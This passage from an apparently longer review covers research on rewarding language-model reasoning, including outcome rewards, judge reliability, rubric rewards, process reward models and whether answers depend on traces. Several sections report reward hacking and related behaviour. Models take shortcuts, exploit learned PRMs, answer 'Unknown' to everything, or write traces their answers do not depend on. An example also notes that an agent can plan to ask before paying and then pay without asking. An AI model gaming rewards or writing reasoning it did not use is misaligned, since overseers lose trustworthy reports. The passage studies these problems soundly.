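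Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not depend on the judge, fine-tuning fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of RLVR. Traces from later stages produced better models, and training on the final model's traces nearly reproduced its single-attempt accuracy on AIME. Even the traces that the judge had marked as flawed became more useful as RLVR progressed. The reasoning had improved in some way, although a trace can teach useful methods and still contain an invalid step.

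### What the judge could detect

The CoT-Pass@K results depend on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues inspected cases in which the judge had rejected every right answer to a problem, and agreed with the critical errors it identified. This supports the judge's rejections in those cases but doesn't show how many flawed traces it accepted.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested that directly. They used simple text edits to make four damaged copies of each of 720 correct solutions. The first copy had a wrong number in the middle, and the second lacked the last quarter of its reasoning. The third had a wrong final answer only at the end, and the fourth had the wrong number everywhere the answer appeared. The table shows how often three judges accepted each version; the truncation figures are approximate.

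| Version of the solution | Original 8B judge | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Wrong number in the middle | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Last quarter of reasoning removed | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 62% | 25% | 54% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. The two larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but accepted more of them when the reasoning repeated the error. Their verdicts depended mainly on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used accepted most wrong answers whether or not the reasoning repeated the error.

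These edits are milder than many real errors. A lenient reader might treat one altered digit as a slip, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each altered number affected the later steps. The judges also rejected many real traces. Among attempts that reached the right answer, Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of those by models from the older Qwen2.5 family and 94.8% of those by newer models. As a result, the average difference between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 19.7 points for the older models but only 4.1 for the newer ones. The newer models may reason better, or they may write traces in which these judges find fewer faults.

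The same ambiguity affects any comparison of a model before and after training. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have learned to produce traces in which the judge can't find an error. If training makes traces tidier, a judge that responds to tidiness will score them higher even if the logic hasn't improved. Four judges gave nearly the same average gap for the older models, but they would also agree if they all relied on the final answer.

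An audit by a model judge can't establish how often reasoning is sound unless people have measured how often that judge accepts flawed traces of the kind being audited. Reading a trace also can't show whether the model used it to reach the answer.

### When a reward for answers favours sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues also proved a theorem about why training on answers alone might improve reasoning. Let q be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound attempt reaches the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages approach

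sound attempts: (1 − q)(α − β) ÷ σ

flawed attempts: −q(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If q is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, then 41% of the answers are right and σ is 0.49. Sound attempts get an average advantage of +1.00 and flawed ones −0.43, so the update makes sound reasoning more common.

The proof requires α to be greater than β, an assumption that Wen and colleagues call the *Logic Prior*. In effect, the answer key verifies the reasoning, with a true-positive rate of α and a false-positive rate of β. The assumption is plausible for competition mathematics, where a flawed derivation rarely ends in the right number, but less plausible elsewhere.

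If a model can answer without using its reasoning, α and β are equal, so both averages are zero and the reward puts no pressure on the reasoning.

A reliable shortcut is worse, because β is an average over all flawed attempts and can hide it. Suppose 30% of attempts are sound and right 90% of the time, as before. Another 10% use an invalid shortcut that always gives the right answer on the training problems. The remaining 60% are flawed in other ways and are right 6.7% of the time. β is still 0.2, so the theorem applies. But the shortcut gets an average advantage of +1.20, more than the +1.00 for sound reasoning, because sound attempts sometimes reach a wrong answer through a slip.

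As training removes other kinds of flawed attempts, the shortcut makes up a larger share of the flawed attempts that remain, and β rises. Once shortcuts outnumber the other flawed attempts by more than about eight to one, β exceeds α and the theorem's conclusion reverses. The assumption can therefore hold at the start of training and fail later.

Wen and colleagues accept that training may reinforce flawed reasoning when the base model has harmful biases or false beliefs. They suspect this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote hard-to-read traces that mixed languages.

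After 400 steps of the paper's own training run, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. Yet for the median question, the judge found sound reasoning in only about 70% of the right answers. The true share may be lower, given how readily this judge accepts errors. The share of sound traces did rise during training, as the theorem predicts. But when all the answers in a group are correct, the group contributes nothing to learning, so a reward for answers can't remove the flawed reasoning that remains.

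### Errors that people found

Human experts can check a derivation more carefully than these judges did, but at much greater cost. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected answers from a range of models to 2,500 university-level questions in mathematics, science and engineering. Their annotators found that 16.98% of the responses were lucky guesses.

The 18 annotators who produced these labels each had to pass a test in their own discipline. A senior inspector checked 50 items in every batch of 300 and sent back any batch with problems in more than 10% of the checked labels.

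However, Wang and colleagues labelled only responses that were hard to judge. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, for eight verdicts on each response and kept only the responses that got split verdicts. The rate among ordinary responses could be much lower. The study also didn't compare models before and after RLVR, so it shows that lucky guesses still occur in modern models, but not that outcome rewards cause them.

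In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Qwen3-4B trained with outcome rewards. Four annotators examined cases from four mathematics benchmarks in which the model gave the right answer with a faulty derivation, and sorted the faults into six types.

| Type of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
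| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing a few cases and declaring a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the right value after invalid steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to fit | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

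These faults differ a lot in severity. A teacher might take off one mark for failing to rule out division by zero, but a miracle step leaves the answer without any support. Any figure for the share of unsound traces therefore depends on how strict the annotators are.

Some of the coincidences are hard to spot. One problem puts a point through the same sequence of three movements six times and asks for its starting position. The model needed to reverse all six rounds, but it counted each movement as a round and reversed only two. Its answer was still right because two rounds always return the point to where it began, so reversing two gives the same position as reversing six.

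Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from memory. They made the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. A random 64 of AIME's thousand possible answers would include the right one 6.4% of the time, so the model clearly had information about the answers before it reasoned. The link between miracle steps and memory is only a correlation, but a recalled answer fits the shortcut in the calculation above, since it earns the full reward whatever the derivation looks like.

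Larger models made these errors too. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had a faulty derivation. On this deliberately difficult set, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers had faulty derivations, as did 12 of 25 from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Both models were released in 2025.

### Rewarding the derivation as well

If right answers alone are a weak signal, trainers can also require good reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained two base models in two ways, both using GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. One version rewarded any right answer, while the other rewarded a right answer only if the verifier also approved the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

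| Model and test | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 21.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of seven tests | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, AIME 2024 | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, average of seven tests | 43.2 | 47.1 |

The gains were not universal. On SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, the larger model fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

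The verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right verdict on only 45.9% of the lucky guesses in the benchmark, and CompassVerifier, a model built to check answers, was right on 4.7%. A weak verifier can still help in training, because a lucky guess that passes about half the time receives about half the reward of one that always passes. But the same verifier would accept more than half of these lucky guesses if it were used to check single finished answers.

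Across five verifiers, higher accuracy on the PRIME benchmark correlated with better results after training. The sample is small, and the more accurate verifiers were mostly larger models, so other differences between them may contribute to the correlation. The tests after training scored only final answers, so they show that penalizing bad derivations can improve accuracy but don't measure how much sounder the derivations became.

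Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme, or *rubric*, for each training problem, with points for steps such as checking conditions and justifying conclusions. They then trained a small model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 and used that score as the reward. The scoring model identified flawed solutions better than an existing process reward model, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 0.69 against 0.38, but 17.6% of the solutions with the top score were still flawed.

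Gemini judged whether the trained models' right answers on AIME 2024 had sound derivations. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model rewarded for right answers produced at least one sound solution for 26.7% of the problems, and the model trained with rubrics did so for 62.6%. A perfect checker of derivations could therefore find sound solutions to more than twice as many problems after rubric training, so better training can also give a later check more to select from.

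The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer derivations, which have more opportunities for small mistakes.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the reward model and judged the results, so training and evaluation may share the errors it misses. When checked against human labels, Gemini's judgments had an F1 score of 0.90 and showed no preference for the rubric-trained model, which makes a large distortion less likely. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) instead had the model being trained write its own rubrics, which also improved results on average over rewarding answers alone.

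All these rewards judge a derivation as a whole. Experiments with PRMs, which score each step, raise separate problems about assigning credit.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A derivation can be flawless even if the model's answer was fixed before the model wrote it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduced two metrics that don't require judging whether the steps are valid.

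*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full trace of T tokens:

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here each distribution has two outcomes, giving that answer or not. If the probability of that answer is 0.9 throughout the trace, CIR is zero. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

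*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether the trace contains enough information to determine an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without every necessary step. *CRoS* (2026), a later paper on rewards for causally important reasoning, points out that SR doesn't directly measure whether the model used the trace.

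Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, using 20,000 examples of each and rewarding only the answers. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. Both tended to rise only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

They then trained the model to answer the same tasks with no reasoning. On average, the version without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate on tasks where both metrics had ended below 0.15, and about 18 points less accurate on the others. So the traces with low scores were contributing little. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

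The same kind of training had the opposite effect on the hardest problems in MATH. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This suggests that RLVR strengthens the link between reasoning and answer when the model needs the reasoning to succeed. Other studies found a weaker link after training, according to the review of earlier work in *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality.

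Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before RLVR, on traces that a stronger model, o3-mini, wrote as if teaching a student. They tried it on eight tasks with scores near zero. These are approximate values at the end of RLVR.

| Example traces before RLVR | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
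| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. The fine-tuning covered only the reasoning text, not the final answers, so the model seems to have learned an approach that RLVR then improved.

The second remedy needed no example traces. Yu and colleagues added SR or CIR to the reward, weighted equally with the reward for the answer. Rewarding either metric generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its trace, so they also removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained. The added rewards did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the base model almost never succeeded.

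### Valid, sufficient and used

The audits disagree partly because they measure different properties. A trace is *valid* if its steps are correct, *sufficient* if a reader can work out the answer from it, and *used* if the model's answer depends on it. The example of Beth's cookies shows that a trace can have some of these properties without the others.

| Trace | Valid? | Sufficient? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
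| 4 × 2 = 8; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6, from a model that would have answered 6 anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 + 2 = 6, from a model that gives another answer without this step | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Find the total and share it equally", from a model that gives another answer without this step | Yes, as far as it goes | No | Yes |

Wen and colleagues found that RLVR can make valid traces more common on competition problems, but Mang and colleagues found that many right answers still have faulty derivations. Yu and colleagues found that RLVR can also weaken the link between trace and answer on puzzles that a model can solve directly. The Logic Prior connects these results. Rewarding right answers favours sound steps when flawed reasoning seldom produces those answers, but the effect weakens when the model can recall the answer, take a shortcut or skip the reasoning.

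The dispute over Pass@K is harder to settle. Yue and colleagues read the base model's traces for a few difficult problems and found sound ones for most of the problems, while the judge in the later study rejected many of the base model's right answers on similar problems. The studies differed in how strictly they assessed traces and how many they covered. A larger human audit of the same traces could resolve the dispute, especially if the readers didn't know which model had written each one.

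Which property matters depends on what the user needs. A valid and complete derivation proves its conclusion even if the model guessed the answer first, so a student can rely on it, and an external proof checker can verify it, without information about how the model works. Someone who reads an agent's trace to learn why it made a payment needs the trace to show the reasoning the agent actually used. If a rule requires the agent to ask for confirmation before paying, the record of its actions is the evidence that matters, because an agent can write a valid plan to ask and then pay without asking.

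## Experiments that reward each step of the reasoning

Rewarding correct answers can leave flawed reasoning steps in place, so researchers have also tried rewarding the steps. Whether this improves reasoning depends partly on what the step scores measure, which can differ considerably between process reward models (PRMs).

### Where step labels come from

The most direct way to judge each step is to have people do it. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, where a neutral step might be valid but a poor suggestion. They used the labels only up to the first incorrect step. The 800,000 labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A process reward model (PRM) learns little from obvious errors, so the labellers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions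 this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

People often disagree about whether a reasoning step is correct. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their labelled solutions because the annotators agreed too little with other annotators or the problem was ambiguous.

A cheaper way to label steps requires only an answer key. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) gives Math-Shepherd as an example. With ten completions per step, labeling an eight-step solution takes 80 completions but no human work. Developers can also arrange the completions as a tree, so that several solutions share their early steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes tree search as the most effective way to produce labels at scale.

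Labels can also come from software that checks logic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites recent work that trains step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. The tools' verdicts may be exact, but the trained verifier only predicts them and can still be wrong.

### A reachable answer and a correct step

The completion method measures whether a model can still get the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. One example, with invented completion counts, is the problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies for 16 people.

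| First step | Correct? | Completions that reach 6, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | Yes | 9 |
| 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 cookies per person from each batch | Yes | 4 |
| Two dozen is 20, so there are 4 × 20 = 80 cookies | No | 5 |
| 4 + 2 = 6 cookies per person | No | 10 |

The second step is correct, but it leads to a calculation with fractions that this model often gets wrong. The third step is wrong, but the model corrects the error half the time. The last step is nonsensical, but it gets a perfect score because the answer is already written. A model rewarded with these scores would learn to prefer the nonsensical step to either correct one.

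*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also distinguishes between labelling a step by its expected contribution to the final answer and labelling it by its local correctness. Instructions to human annotators can mix the two. Uesato and colleagues told annotators that a major mistake was either incorrect information or a step that would have to be undone to reach the solution. Under the labelling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025), a logical step can count as good even if it leads in the wrong direction. An accurate calculation that leads to a dead end could therefore be labelled a mistake in Uesato and colleagues' dataset and a good step in VersaPRM's.

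The choice of labels can make a large difference. ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that every step is correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for two PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on completion labels scored 28.9, and the one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5.

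On the hardest set, the PRM trained on completion labels located the first error in 4% of flawed solutions and marked 95% of correct solutions as correct. The PRM trained on human labels located the first error in 30% of flawed solutions and marked 86% of correct solutions as correct. The two sets of labels also covered different solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap.

### Wrong answers and wrong steps

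Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback on a language task, using GSM8K and a model with 70 billion parameters. In their outcome method, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem and was trained on those with the right answer, for up to five rounds. In the simplest process method, it was trained to imitate human solutions, without any reward. At test time, the system chose among 96 samples by majority vote or with a learned verifier.

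| Training | Choice at use | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Verifier trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from a verifier trained on answers | The same kind of verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Verifier trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
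| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two methods gave similar answers, but the model trained only on right answers made more mistakes in its reasoning. In one solution, it worked out that somebody used six face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and correctly concluded that two days took 12 masks. The figures for wrong steps are rough. They come from 200 problems per model, and the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, or 31.7% if only one did.

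Replacing the direct reward for answers with a verifier's scores cut the rate of wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%, although the verifier was also trained only on final answers. Its step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that it was easier for the verifier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

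The bottom row of the table shows the results of using the step scores as the reward. At each step, the model proposed 96 continuations, kept the one that the PRM scored highest and continued from it. It then learned from the finished solutions. The PRM stayed fixed throughout, so the results cover all the combinations of training and checking that most studies omit. The table gives the percentages of wrong answers.

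| Training | One answer | Majority of 96 | PRM-weighted vote over 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Imitation, then PRM scores | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

Training on the step scores raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the model gave a single answer, but by only 1.2 points when the PRM also helped choose the answer. After training, the PRM's advantage over voting fell from 8.2 points to 4.7, and from 37% of the remaining errors to 27%. Checking was still useful after training, but the two were substitutes by both measures, as theory predicts when one verifier does both jobs. With 1,319 test problems, a difference of about one point could be due to chance.

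Training on PRM scores may also have had little left to improve, because imitation and selection had already reduced wrong steps to 3.5%. The rate after the training was 3.8%, which is indistinguishable from 3.5%.

Better reasoning steps can also make a verifier more useful. When a system could decline to answer 30% of the questions, chosen by the verifier's score, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the imitation-trained model and about threefold for the model trained only on right answers. Uesato and colleagues suggested that a verifier's confidence is more reliable when right answers usually come with right steps, but did not test this explanation.

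### The best-known PRM result is about selection

"Let's Verify Step by Step" (Lightman et al., 2023) compared ways of training a verifier and left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. It is often cited as evidence that rewarding steps is better than rewarding answers, but it did not test either as a reward for training that model. The verifiers chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Choosing the solution that the process reward model (PRM), a verifier trained on step-level labels, scored highest gave the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting.

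The verifier trained on final answers had learned from about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, whose training solutions were chosen because it was likely to misjudge them. To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Verifiers trained on the large PRM's step labels did best, followed by those trained on its labels for whole solutions. Those trained only on whether the final answer was correct did worst, probably because that check also marks lucky guesses as correct.

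The PRM also did better on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 72.9% correct against 63.8% for the answer-trained verifier. Its advantage on MATH grew with the number of candidates, even though a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that the PRM scores highly. But the researchers graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. The experiment therefore supports using a PRM to check answers at inference time, but it doesn't show how sound the chosen derivations were or what a model would learn from the PRM's scores.

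### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, deciding whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training.

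The first two problems are less serious for GSM8K, where solutions consist of short lines of arithmetic. A reasoning model may write thousands of words, try an approach, abandon it and return to it later. A wrong step that the model soon corrects has little effect on its conclusion, but a PRM that marks everything after the first mistake as incorrect would penalize the correction too.

The DeepSeek researchers agreed that PRMs were good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found that their benefits in large-scale training were small compared with the extra computation. They also wrote that their failures did not show that such methods cannot work. Their account is useful because it comes from a large training project, but it gives no scores for the attempt and is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

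### Step rewards in newer training runs

Developers have since tried to fix these problems while keeping step scores. *Stop Summation* (2025) adds a check of the final answer, partly because its models learned to exploit the PRM. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a verifier to control when step scores count in GRPO. rStar-Math, which the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, trains its step model on comparisons between steps, since it can be easier to judge which of two steps is better than to score each one accurately.

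Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, scored reasoning steps with a program instead of a learned PRM. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using GRPO. The program compared the model's calculations with those in a reference solution, and the step reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

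| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces | Deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |

The step reward gave final-answer accuracy ten points higher than the answer reward. A plausible reason is that a small model often gets every attempt at a problem wrong. The answer reward then scores all the attempts the same, while the step reward can still favour the one that got furthest. However, mixing 10% step reward with 90% answer reward gave 49.3% accuracy, lower than the answer reward alone.

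Palandye and colleagues conclude that step rewards improve the reasoning as well as the answers, but their steps-only model had the lowest share of valid traces. GPT-4o, which they used to classify the errors, often found contradictions in the steps-only model's long solutions. The reward checked only whether the numbers matched, so it did little to encourage consistency in the surrounding text. It also gave no credit for a valid calculation missing from the reference, such as finding that each person gets 1.5 cookies from each batch.

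These figures come from one training run per reward, and the validity figures cover only 45 questions, so 22% is ten traces. The 90/10 mixture produced good answers and the most valid traces, but repeated runs are needed to tell whether this was luck.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, studied problems so hard that rewarding answers trained the wrong behavior. Each question gives relations between the prices of dishes and asks for one price, which takes 5 to 14 linked calculations to find. Half of the questions omit a necessary relation, so the correct answer is "Unknown".

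After ordinary GRPO, all three small models tested answered "Unknown" to every question, which was correct only for the unanswerable ones. The models had almost never solved an answerable question before training, so in most groups of attempts at those questions, every attempt failed and the group gave no training signal. The models could still earn a reward by answering "Unknown" to the unanswerable questions.

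Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a correct worked solution to each group. If seven attempts fail and the eighth is the worked solution, the solution gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the model learns to imitate the solution's steps. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved the most, and afterward answered 99.3% of both answerable and unanswerable questions correctly. A model with 3 billion parameters reached 39.4% on answerable questions and 91.9% on unanswerable ones.

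The reward in this method depends only on the answer, and the information about steps comes from the example. The example was not always necessary. When training began with easier problems and rewarded only the answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 94.9% on answerable questions and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 99.0%, although the smallest model still failed. Some models apparently needed help with the steps only until they could occasionally succeed.

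A model that answers questions from retrieved documents can reason correctly from a fact the documents don't support. For example, a passage might date a bridge to 1932 while the model writes, "The bridge opened in 1923, so it was open before the war." The PRM in *PRO-Step* (2026) therefore scores each step both for its logic and for whether the retrieved passages support it. These scores guide a search for pairs of better and worse steps, and the model then trains on the pairs. This brings the reward closer to what a reader needs from a sourced answer, although the passages can support a step that didn't influence the model's conclusion.

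### Does training on answers already teach step judgement?

Feng and colleagues argue that separate PRMs may be unnecessary because reinforcement learning on answers already teaches a model to judge steps. On ProcessBench, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored 83.5 and 83.7, while the best trained PRM in their comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. In their own experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on answers became better at solving problems and finding errors. On two of the four problem sets, much of the improvement in finding errors came in the first 80 training steps.

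A model also tends to judge solutions more accurately when it can solve the problem itself. Based on counts reported by Feng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-following model, the figures were 73% and 31%. Some problems are harder both to solve and to judge, so solving ability may not cause all of this difference. The difference is still a concern for self-verification, because users most need a check on the problems that the model can't solve.

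They next tested whether a PRM still helped such models choose among their own answers. With 64 samples, the 72-billion-parameter PRM did no better than majority voting for either QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. When the models scored their own solutions, QwQ-32B rose from 86.7% to 90.0% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 86.7% on AIME 2024 but rose from 76.7% to 83.3% on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these gains are one and two problems, respectively.

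The self-checks were much weaker on difficult problems. On one, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, and only two of the 55 were correct. Three of the 64 were correct, so the check slightly lowered the share of correct solutions, from 4.7% to 3.6%. DeepSeek-R1 approved 35% of its correct solutions and 21% of its incorrect ones across the 14 difficult problems listed for it, so approval raised the odds that a solution was correct by a factor of about 1.7.

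These results show that a model can learn to find errors without step rewards. They don't show that its own steps are sound, because ProcessBench only tests how well it judges solutions it is given. The selection tests scored only final answers, so they don't show whether a PRM would have picked better derivations.

### A step verifier trained without step labels

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) turned this side effect into a method called TIPS. The model reads a solution it did not write, reasons about it, labels every step and then decides whether the whole solution is right. Its reward is 1 if the final verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't directly affect the reward, but GRPO reinforces them along with the rest of a successful response.

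This method used only 3,200 labelled solutions and raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The model scored higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and every trained process reward model in the comparison, but lower than o1-mini (87.9). A version that gave its labels without first reasoning gained only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the same model with reasoning.

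The result extends what Uesato and colleagues saw in their answer-trained verifier, and Fan and colleagues give a condition for when it should happen:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the model's written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y. R is what the model already represents before it reasons, and D is whether the solution is right. The three terms on the right measure how uncertain the verdict is before reasoning, how much uncertainty comes from the remaining errors in the verdicts (P_e is the error rate), and how uncertain the outcome would be even if all the step labels were known.

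Suppose the outcome starts as uncertain as a coin toss (1 bit), and the model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If knowing the step labels leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the labels leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps. The bound also fails if the model can guess the outcome without reasoning, a weakness shared by rewards for solving problems.

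The experiments fit this account. On agent tasks, where a run can fail because of an action the agent never took, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. One weaker model kept getting better at judging mathematics answers, while its judgement of individual steps peaked and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had found a shortcut to judging the answers.

A large improvement in judging steps can also make little difference to selecting solutions. TIPS training raised the 4-billion-parameter verifier's ProcessBench score by 25 points. But when the verifier chose among eight solutions from another model, training only increased how often it picked a right answer from 72.8% to 73.3%, averaged over five test sets. Majority voting gave 67.8%, and picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 78.1%.

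A high ProcessBench score also does not establish that a verifier would make a good training reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* points out that an accurate reward model can be ineffective for training if it gives similar scores to all of a model's attempts. TIPS greatly reduces the resources needed to build step verifiers, which weakens DeepSeek's objection about labelling, but its objections about defining steps and reward hacking remain.

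### When the steps improve and when only the score does

The strongest evidence here that step-sensitive rewards can improve reasoning comes from human readers. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the fall from 12.4% to 5.5% came from replacing a reward based directly on the answer with one from a verifier that had learned to recognize good steps. Both versions started from a model prompted with only five worked examples, whose early solutions contained many flawed steps. Rubric rewards for whole derivations also reduced unsupported jumps. But when a model had already learned from good human solutions and a PRM was choosing its outputs, adding step rewards in training made no detectable difference to its steps.

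The way a system combines step scores also matters. Suppose correct steps score 1, wrong steps score 0, and a three-step solution has one wrong step. Averaging the scores gives 0.67, and adding a correct but useless step raises this to 0.75. Multiplying them gives zero in both cases. The steps-only reward in the small-model experiment was an average, and it produced long solutions, few of which had valid traces, despite its length penalty. An average can still help a weak model by giving partial credit, so a sensible compromise is to combine it with a reward for the answer and have someone check the steps separately.

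That separate check has to measure the property the user wants. Final answers can't provide it, and neither can the PRM that supplied the reward, since training may only have taught the model to write steps that PRM scores highly. For a mathematical proof, the check could be a proof checker or an expert who doesn't know how the model was trained. For a sourced answer, it should compare the claims with the documents. If step scores rise while this independent measure stays flat, the model has learned to get higher scores from the PRM without reasoning more reliably.

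## Experiments that train against verifiers with known faults

Researchers need a second measurement, more accurate than the reward, to tell whether a rising reward reflects real improvement. Some therefore choose tasks where they have one. They train a model against a faulty verifier and score the same outputs with a better verifier that has no influence on training.

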